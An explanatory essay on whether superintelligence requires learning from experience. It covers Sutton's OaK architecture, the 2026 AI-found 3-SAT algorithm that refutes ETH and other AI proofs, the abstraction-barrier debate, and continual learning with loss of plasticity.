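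Two other new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached the top level of human play in the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for learning from scratch, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate human games, and versions without human data played much worse in the company's tests. StarCraft II gives a player far more possible actions than Go does, and a player acting at random almost never finds a sensible long-term plan.

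If Ineffable succeeds, it will show that a superintelligence can be built without human data. Showing that human data is harmful would also require its system to outperform one that used the same amount of computation but started from human text.

### Sutton on goals

Sutton's objection to language models is more basic. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He says language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if they acted. Without a goal, he argues, no output is better than another, so a model cannot detect its mistakes.

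Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton disagreed, because the predictions don't influence the tokens that arrive. Patel replied that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case, closer to calculation. A system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by itself, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them.

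This concession narrows the objection considerably. Pretraining has no goal in Sutton's sense, but RL gives a model a goal. Developers now use RL for programming and computer tasks as well as mathematics. The remaining question is how many goals have results that a system can observe often enough to learn from.

Sutton also says that language models are never surprised. Suppose a model advises a shop to cut its prices and predicts that sales will rise, but they fall. A system that learned from experience would change what it expects of shoppers. A language model with fixed weights can take the result into account for the rest of the conversation, but can still give the next shop the same advice. Patel replies that models revise their approach within a chain of thought. Silver and Sutton's paper supports Patel's point, because it counts adaptation within the context window as a form of learning,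 but in the interview Sutton requires a lasting change.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's deeper reason for wanting agents to never stop learning is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. This has to be true if the world contains other agents as complex as the agent itself. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

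A small example shows why this holds even if the world never changes. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x², but an agent can store only a straight line. The line that fits best over the whole range from 0 to 6 is y = 6x − 6, which is wrong by 6 at either end. If the agent is currently near x = 5, it can use y = 10x − 25 instead, which is wrong by at most 0.25 between 4.5 and 5.5. When it moves to x = 1, it needs a different line. No amount of training beforehand removes the need to adjust, because the agent has only enough memory for one line at a time.

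A defender of language models can reply that a network with a trillion weights can store a great many lines, and that the text in its context window helps determine which one it uses. The example also doesn't show where the first line should come from. The hypothesis is a good argument for continuing to learn after pretraining, not for skipping pretraining.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton and his former student Javed argue from the hypothesis that synthetic data is "a big mistake", because a program that generates data describes a much smaller world than the real one. People also have to decide which data is worth generating. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Developers would need experts who understood the problem before they could train the drone on synthetic data, but not if it learned from its own flights.

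The interviewer objected that some recent self-driving cars trained mainly in simulation and needed only some further training for real roads. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with reality and fixing it. He and Sutton accept learning from simulations, but want the agent to build the simulator and correct it from experience. Their point about human labour is weaker where a model can create its own tasks and a program can check them, as in Absolute Zero, but the drone can be checked only by flying it.

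### How OaK works

Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a skill, consisting of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. The abstract of his talk at the NeurIPS conference, *The Oak Architecture*, sets out a cycle of five steps. yima-gu (2025), in *The Era of Experience*, illustrates them with a door:

1. The agent constructs a feature, a property that it can recognise in its observations, such as the door being open.
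2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the feature true.
3. It practises until it has an option that solves the subproblem, in this case a reliable way to open doors.
4. It learns a model of the option's results, for example that opening this door gives access to the hallway.
5. It uses the model to plan, treating "open the door" as one step.

Planning with options greatly reduces the number of sequences an agent has to compare. If opening a door takes 40 small movements and the agent has ten choices for each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences for that one door. An agent that has five options and plans three options ahead has only 5³, or 125, sequences to compare.

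The cycle then repeats. Once the agent can reach the hallway, it can construct features that involve it, and these lead to new subproblems and broader options. Sutton hopes that repetition will eventually produce very abstract knowledge. Hu Hanyan (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton thinks a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and that he considers it extremely narrow to build world models as low-level simulators of physics.

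The agent needs some way to avoid practising useless skills. Sutton and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the second and third steps in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where each option kept counting the agent's ordinary reward while it pursued its feature. A robot would therefore not learn to open doors by breaking them if breaking things reduced its reward.

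Sutton also wants agents to choose what to practise, as infants do when they examine a toy until they stop learning from it and then lose interest. In Jin Yezi's interview *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), he proposes rewarding agents for learning progress itself. For example, if practice with a toy reduces the agent's prediction error from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3. It earns nothing from a toy it has already mastered, because the error stays near zero. It also earns nothing from random flickering on a screen, because the error stays high, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise alone would watch the flickering forever.

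Every part of OaK learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. A weight that encodes a building's layout should change more slowly than one that encodes where people have left the chairs. The agent learns the step sizes too. Roughly, a weight's step size grows if recent errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction, and shrinks if they push it back and forth.

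Researchers have built most of these parts separately. In 1990, Sutton published a planning system that learned its own model, and in 1992 he published a method for learning step sizes in simple networks. In 1999, he, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave a general theory of options. Nobody has built an agent that runs the whole cycle and keeps producing more abstract features. Hu reports that Sutton considers OaK complete in theory but not yet possible to implement. One obstacle is that deep networks tend to lose old skills, or the ability to learn new ones, when training never stops. Sutton calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable" by continual backpropagation, which he helped develop.

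### Oak Lab's aims and dates

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. In his announcement, quoted in Constantin (2026), *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". This view of today's methods is much less favourable than that of the 2025 paper, which presented today's technology as a sufficient foundation.

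The lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts while it learns and plans in real time, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* (2026). Twenty watts is a common estimate of the human brain's power use. Present hardware would need far more. Reading a byte from fast computer memory typically takes roughly 30 picojoules. If the agent stored each parameter in one byte and read all of them ten times a second, the reading alone would take about 300 watts. Sutton told Jin that he wants parallel hardware that doesn't move data between memory and processor. An agent could also save energy by using only a small share of its parameters at a time.

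Sutton's estimates of when this might happen vary. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* gives five to ten years for the trillion-parameter agent. At a conference in July 2026, he said that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. He told Jin that the industry's median estimate was 2040, but that it could come as early as 2030 or as late as 2060.

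### Whether to start from human data

People who say that superintelligence must learn from experience may mean that human data alone is not enough, or they may be making the stronger claim that human data is useless or harmful, even as a starting point.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues for the weak claim, and Ineffable's plan fits the strong one. Sutton has supported both. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but "has always turned out to be bad". In the Sequoia interview, he said there was nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed added that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. Patel thinks most supporters of language models accept the weak claim and expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but want to begin with a language model.

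Sutton attributes the bad record to researchers becoming attached to human knowledge and neglecting methods that scale better, a pattern he described in *The Bitter Lesson*. This is a claim about researchers, so it could be true even if human data were technically an excellent start. "Always" is also too strong, because AlphaGo and AlphaProof both started from human examples and went on to do things their developers could not.

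Human data can hinder a system by making it less likely to try unusual actions. AlphaGo's network estimated that a human would play its 37th move against Lee Sedol about once in 10,000 games. A learner that sampled 16 moves from that network would have had a 0.16% chance of trying the move, compared with 4.8% if it had picked 16 times at random from the roughly 325 empty points. AlphaGo still found the move because its search also considered moves that the network rated as unlikely.

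In long tasks, a network that starts with random weights is at an overwhelming disadvantage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of writing one particular 200-token proof at random is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if a vast number of different proofs were acceptable, the network would never write one and so would never receive a reward. It would have to start with far easier problems, which someone or something would have to supply, and work up to harder ones.

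Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the Patel interview in his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) by comparing pretraining with evolution. He pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution has already equipped it to. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use human text as a crude substitute. Karpathy likens the resulting models to ghosts distilled from human writing rather than to animals, but he regards improving them as a legitimate route.

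The comparison shows that natural learners don't start from nothing, but evolution and pretraining supply very different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most 0.8 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The genome has far less room for knowledge, so it must mostly pass on body plans, instincts and ways of learning. Sutton could accept evolution's contribution and still doubt that text is a good replacement for it.

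Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), compares human data to fossil fuels, which a civilisation may need before it can build solar panels. He also argues that imitation and RL differ only in degree. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a model guesses the next token and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the text. On average, the RL update then has exactly the same direction as the pretraining update, but is multiplied by p, the probability the model gives the correct token. When p is 0.01, the pretraining update is 100 times as large. By this reasoning, pretraining is an efficient form of RL for cases where someone has already written down the right answer. Sutton's objection still applies, because the model is rewarded for agreeing with a text that may be wrong.

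### Where experience is expensive

Learning without human examples has had its clearest successes in games, where simulation is fast and exact. Real experiments are far slower. A company with 1,000 automated laboratories, each running one week-long experiment at a time, would complete 52,000 experiments a year. At that rate, it would need about 850 years to match the 44 million games that AlphaZero played to master chess. A scientist manages with far fewer experiments because previous scientists have ruled out most of the bad ideas. Human text contains the results of that work, so it is most valuable where experience is slow or expensive to get.

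One answer is to make real experience easier to get. Sutton told Jin about a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project to build robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error, because present robots break too easily. A learned world model would also help, because an agent could practise on the model's predictions between real trials. But errors in the learned model may have limited MuZero even in Atari games, and a laboratory is much harder to predict.

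An agent can gain a lot of experience with software quickly, since it can run a program thousands of times an hour. Medicine is slower, and Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials will still take time however well an AI designs the drug. They present this as a possible safety benefit, because it could slow AI's self-improvement. It also limits how much a system that relied only on its own experience could learn about medicine.

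### Reinforcement learning on language models as experience

Another objection is that developers already do what Silver and Sutton recommend. A language model learns from experience when it writes a program, runs it and learns from the result. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* cites DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on language models as a sign of the transition to this kind of learning. Sutton told Jin that the arrival of agents was bringing the industry back to learning from experience after eight disappointing years of concentrating on human data.

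Current systems have the proposed features to different degrees. They act through computers, and many of their rewards depend on whether a program passes tests. Their reasoning also departs somewhat from human reasoning, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages showed. They fall furthest short on the continuous stream of experience, because their weights stop changing when developers release the model.

Javed mentions an exception, the coding tool Cursor, which, as he understands it, collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights. He accepts this as continual learning but finds it inefficient, since a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. He would prefer each user's copy to learn separately. This disagreement is about how often a model should learn and for whom, and a developer could take either approach starting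 from a language model.

### Learning from other people

Patel's other main argument was that people learn a lot by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate skills. An Arctic hunter must know how to find a seal, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. Nobody could work all of this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements.

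Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but said it described a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also denied that even school provides examples of the right output. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but cannot tell the child how to move the tongue and lips to say so. The child has to discover those movements by trying.

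This is a good point about how children learn to speak, but a child can learn a fact about France from a teacher without visiting the country. Learning from experience is also not enough to produce technology, since squirrels do it throughout their lives without developing any. If superintelligence means outperforming a research field, the relevant human achievement is science, which depends on both experiments and a written record of other people's results.

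Sutton himself expects future robots to begin as copies of earlier ones and continue learning from there. Like a language model, they would start with knowledge they had not discovered themselves. The main difference would be that they inherited it from a machine that had tested it.

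## Whether AI proofs of open problems go beyond recombined human knowledge

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible abstraction barrier: AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be very good at absorbing and recombining existing concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones. Such a system could still be superhuman, but only because of its speed and memory. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science, so researchers can now compare this hypothesis with real discoveries.

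### The abstraction barrier

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, who argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because it only manipulates symbols, and it takes an agent that has experiences to connect those symbols to physical reality. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner makes a related argument about consciousness, rejecting the view that experience arises from a system's abstract pattern of causes and effects, whatever the system is made of.

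This version of the barrier depends on a disputed theory of mind. A weaker version, which does not depend on that theory, holds only that a system given ready-made concepts gets little practice in making its own. If the weaker version is right, different training could remove the barrier. Genewein and colleagues suggest interactive learning and reinforcement learning (RL).

They ask what a present-day model could do if its training data were just as large but contained no science from Newton onwards. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Silver and Sutton make a similar point with their example of an agent trained on the reasoning of earlier centuries.

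The prediction is probably right, but it doesn't distinguish machines from people, because nobody educated in 1650 worked out relativity either. That took more than 250 years, during which many people contributed concepts and measurements one after another. A fair comparison would give the machine the same library and instruments as a human community, and the same chance to build on its own results.

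Demis Hassabis has proposed a more practical test, in which an AI that knows only what physicists knew before Einstein tries to rediscover relativity. People wrote far too little before Newton to train a large model, but much more text exists from the early twentieth century. Developers would have to keep later knowledge out of the training data, since a modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret because the model might have had too little text or computation.

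Eliezer Yudkowsky has made nearly the opposite claim. In a passage quoted by the blogger titotal, he writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. This is trivially true of AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis from the start. But the video could not show that relativity was correct, because near the Earth's surface relativity's predictions for the apple differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. A real system can consider only a tiny fraction of the possible hypotheses, so it needs a way to come up with the right one, and the barrier concerns that ability.

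### Results, methods and concepts

A discovery can contribute a new result, method or concept. A new result is an answer that nobody had before. A new method reaches answers in a way nobody had used, and also works on other problems. A new concept lets people ask questions they could not previously state. Around 1830, for example, Évariste Galois used the concept of a group, which describes the symmetries of an object, to explain why some equations have no solution in terms of roots. Mathematicians and physicists later used groups to ask new questions about geometry, crystals and subatomic particles.

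The abstraction barrier rules out only new concepts. A system can get new results, and even new methods, by recombining old ones, so an AI proof of a famous theorem isn't automatically evidence against the barrier.

The proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem is certainly a new result. Mukunda (2026) reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that mathematicians had been stuck on the equations since the 1930s, and that OpenAI said its models needed 88 hours. But a short solving time doesn't show how original the ideas were. Judging originality requires examining the proof itself, and outside experts have explained one of the year's other results in enough detail to do that.

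### The 3-SAT algorithm

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition, or clause, requires at least one of three things, for example that x is true, y is false or z is true. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true or false to n variables, so trying them all takes over a billion attempts for 30 variables. Faster methods existed, but each extra variable still multiplied their running time by a fixed factor.

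In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that no algorithm could avoid this. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that disprove it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the exponential part of OpenAI's running time as

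2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent per variable is therefore log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor. With logarithms to base 2, this is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when n is 2^10,000, and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. It eventually falls below any fixed c, but slowly.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens in the process, roughly the length of a hundred books. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

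*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm works. It turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of the strings it shares. The task is to multiply the corresponding entries, one from each table, for every possible choice of strings, and add up the products.

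In a small example with shorter clauses, nodes A and B share the bit x, A and C share y, and B and C share z. A's table entry is 1 if x or y is true and 0 otherwise. B's is 1 if x or z is true, and C's is 1 unless y and z are both true. The product of the three entries is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so summing it over the eight settings of x, y and z gives the number of solutions, which is 3.

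Adding up every product takes as long as trying every setting. Earlier researchers had two main faster methods. A contraction tree combines the tables two at a time in a fixed order. A rank-one method rewrites the sum so that each term is a product with a separate factor for each node. In large networks with S shared bits in total, a contraction tree takes at least about 2^(4S/9) steps and a rank-one method at least about 2^(S/2). Neither method can disprove ETH, because 4/9 and 1/2 are fixed fractions.

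Anthropic's algorithm combines the two approaches. Suppose two nodes that share a bit each have their own copy of it, a and b. The requirement that the copies agree is equivalent to multiplying by

½ (1 + (−1)^a × (−1)^b)

which is 1 if a and b are equal and 0 if they differ. This replaces one connection with two terms in which the nodes are separate. Doing this for every connection would save nothing, because the number of terms doubles with each bit. The algorithm instead rewrites a whole set of connections together as a sum of positive and negative terms. Each term leaves a network that is cheap to combine in some order, and the order can differ from one term to the next. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

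Each level of repetition squares the number of nodes, K, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2, or about 0.7. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K), which explains the √(log n) in the running time.

Much of this was already in the literature. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including work on how much computation it takes to combine networks of tables. Majdoddin's smallest version of the method uses the eight-square identity, a formula known since the nineteenth century. To handle formulas with very many clauses, the algorithm that disproves Impagliazzo and Paturi's hypothesis relies on sparsification, a technique the two developed with Francis Zane.

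Majdoddin also asked whether the combination was new or equivalent to an older method. With three nodes or fewer, it offers no improvement over rank-one methods. With four nodes, if each shared string has N possible values, every rank-one method and every contraction tree needs at least N⁴ steps when used alone. The combination needs about N^3.93, using the fastest matrix multiplication available in October. For an N of one million, that is a modest speedup of about 2.6 times, ignoring smaller costs.

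Other people have since used and simplified the ideas, which is good evidence that AI found a new method as well as a new result. Majdoddin, with help from Claude models, observed that the same recursion disproves a related conjecture about satisfying as many clauses as possible, although the disproof also follows from earlier work. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, notes that they say the main ideas were theirs but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

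The algorithms have no practical use. Even in a favourable case, with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's proven bound beats the best earlier methods only above about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin could lower that threshold only to 2^420, still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's version tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

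The theoretical consequences are also smaller than they first seemed. Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems were hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results survive in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Their hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)), where L is the length of the formula and ε is any positive constant, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Researchers could therefore account for the discovery with an existing hypothesis, which suggests that it is a better method rather than a new way of thinking about hard problems.

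### Old tools in number theory

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, most of which had taken its model about three hours of ordinary computing each. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) single out a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

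Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip. The new theorem excludes zeros with real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, this bound is about 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹².

The proof is 199 pages long and includes a new sieve, a technique for selecting numbers according to their factors. But its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of its originality as "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari nevertheless called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined anyone proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself. The two opinions could both be right if mathematicians already had most of the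 methods but never expected them to work together.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Unlike the 3-SAT algorithm, the proof came from a collaboration with a mathematician, so it is less clear how much of the originality belongs to the AI.

Another proof in the October release concerns whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for whole numbers in 1970. The obvious way to extend that answer was to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain type of formula, but nobody could do it. OpenAI's model proved its result without that definition. The proof also relies on two other AI-proved theorems from the same release.

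In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes an example of recombination. His favourite trick is to replace a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found this trick, and two recent papers connected with it, in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he considers as far apart as they could be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned.

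Sauer also repeats the common remark that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If so, reusing known ideas does not distinguish an AI proof from most human proofs. A system that knew 10,000 techniques could combine them into about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. People have tried very few of these combinations, partly because hardly anyone knows techniques from many distant fields. Recombination could therefore keep producing surprising results for a long time, even if the abstraction barrier is real.

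### How many problems, and what kinds

A few impressive proofs could be exceptions. To measure the overall change, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and about 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, which had four.

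The figures don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The suspicion arises because a computer can search for a single number that disproves a claim about all numbers, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's October release.

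Ranking problems by mentions is a reasonable way to avoid choosing only those that AI has solved, but it measures how much attention a problem gets, which may not match how much originality it requires. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers the rate at which mathematicians solve problems on older lists, such as Hilbert's and Smale's, and calls even that a crude metric. It concluded in August that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to measure.

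Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance, based mainly on mathematicians' opinions. This is better than counting every problem equally, but it doesn't measure novelty. The theorem about the zeta function is extremely significant, though it seems to have needed only a modest addition to existing methods.

OpenAI's model solved or partly solved about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it received. If the rest need new concepts much more often than the solved ones, that would support the abstraction barrier. But they might instead just need longer proofs. Testing newer models on the same list a year later would help distinguish these explanations.

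### Why a solved problem rarely reveals a new concept

The statement of a listed open problem uses concepts that already exist. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls a scientific problem easy, however much work it takes, if it is clear from the beginning what to optimise and which tools could help. The hard problem is to find a new way of describing the subject, as in relativity, genetics or the periodic table. A listed conjecture is only partly easy in this sense, because it is clear what would count as success but often not which tools would help.

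Mathematicians have long said that theorems are only part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Bessis ranks one of his own theorems as his second best, although its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. The achievement there is largely in the preliminaries. A list of open problems is likely to miss such work, because the question may not make sense until someone has written the definitions.

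Solving a stated problem can still lead to a new concept, as it did for Galois. Others may take a long time to notice the concept, and Galois's main papers were not published until 1846, 14 years after his death. It is therefore too early to rule out that one of the hundreds of AI proofs from 2026 contains a new concept. Few people have had time to study them closely, and Anthropic lists human understanding of its 3-SAT paper as "some parts". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

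The best candidate so far is the procedure in Anthropic's algorithm. Majdoddin turned it into a general model of computation, called Signed Network Sums, which includes rank-one methods and contraction trees as special cases. This lets people ask new questions, such as how much the model saves with a fixed number of nodes. But it is a much smaller step than the concept of a group, since it generalises two known models. A person working with Claude also defined it, after another Claude model had found the algorithm.

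The evidence therefore shows new results and at least one new method that goes beyond its predecessors. It does not yet show a concept of the kind the abstraction barrier rules out. It also can't show what imitation alone could achieve, because developers train these models with RL as well as on human text.

Whether it matters for superintelligence that AI proofs go beyond recombined human knowledge depends on the definition. If a superintelligence only has to outperform a research field on stated problems, recombination may be enough in mathematics, where AI has already resolved famous problems far faster than people did. If it also has to match what a field achieves over decades, it will probably need to decide which questions are worth asking and invent the terms to ask them in.

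### Concepts that need experiments

A computer can check a proof without observing anything, but a new concept in physics or biology also has to match what we observe. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. A system could propose new physical laws very quickly, but could confirm them only as fast as chemical reactions, machinery and living organisms allow.

Mathematics is a good test of the strongest version of the abstraction barrier. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, long before Einstein used it to describe gravity. If a system without senses or experiences invented a comparably fruitful concept, that would be strong evidence that forming concepts does not require senses or experiences. Showing that the concept described the physical world would still require measurements, as it did for general relativity.

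AlphaFold is perhaps AI's strongest result in a laboratory science. It can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has measured, which is a new result. But humans supplied the concepts and decided in advance what it should predict, and it needed to learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. It resembles the mathematical proofs in these respects, except that a researcher who wants to be certain of a predicted structure still has to measure it.

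Mukunda argues that AI will help much less with cancer than with mathematics, because drug trials take years however fast the AI is. He grants that intelligence might raise the share of candidate drugs that work, and this could matter more than speed. If one candidate in ten works, a company needs ten trials on average to find a good one. If better predictions raised this to one in two, it would need only two. With five-year trials run one after another, that would save an average of 40 years.

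However, a better hit rate depends on already knowing something relevant. Mukunda cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. An AI could add a thousand more theories, and one of them might be correct, but nobody could tell which without a new experiment. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, consider the step from powerful tools to autonomous scientists a conceptual challenge as well as a technical one. In particle physics, at least, an autonomous scientist would also have to work out which experiment was worth building and wait for its results.

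## What present systems are said to lack

Many researchers have doubted that today's methods can produce AGI, let alone superintelligence. The main survey of their views is in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The association asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

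The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with bodies. The 76% may therefore come from well under 475 people and overrepresent those most interested in AGI.

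The society published the results in March 2025, so the answers predate the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Respondents may not have counted large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) on chains of thought among "current AI approaches", because OpenAI had introduced it only months earlier. The question was about AGI, so the optimists were not necessarily predicting superintelligence.

More recent assessments come from small groups of authors. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 of a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, as it stands, is insufficient for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless calls the sufficiency of current approaches "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Both can be right, because most researchers agree that something is missing, but some expect ordinary engineering to supply it and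 others expect to need a new approach. They most often list continual learning, world models and learning from few examples as the missing abilities.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the first complaint in a June 2025 essay. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one attempt, then gives the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, notes on what went wrong. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play. Patel thought that language models with fixed weights were in a similar position, and that this made them less useful than human employees. He has since become much more optimistic about AI progress. Sutton considers the term "continual learning" redundant. "All learning is continual," he said in the Sequoia Capital interview. He also estimated there that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

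Developers have a good reason to freeze the weights, because a network that learns something new can lose what it learned before. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B requires 3 for the input (1, 1). With weights of (1, 0), the network gets A right but outputs 1 for B. Training on B alone raises both weights equally, because both affect the output equally, until they reach (2, 1). The network now gets B right, but its output for A has changed from 1 to 2.

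The weights (1, 2) would have solved both tasks, and training on A and B together finds them. Developers can therefore prevent much forgetting by mixing old data with new. But they can't retrain a model on all of its trillions of old tokens after every conversation.

A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is dead units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, small changes to its weights don't change its output, so training stops adjusting them and the unit keeps outputting zero.

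*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed that a network can get worse at learning new tasks as it trains on more of them. It used thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then moved on to another pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

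In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published an expanded study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in *Nature*. They trained an 18-layer network to recognise five kinds of object, then added five more at a time until there were 100. By the end, it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the ground kept changing. Its walking improved at first and then got much worse.

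### Continual backpropagation

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score for each hidden unit:

usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

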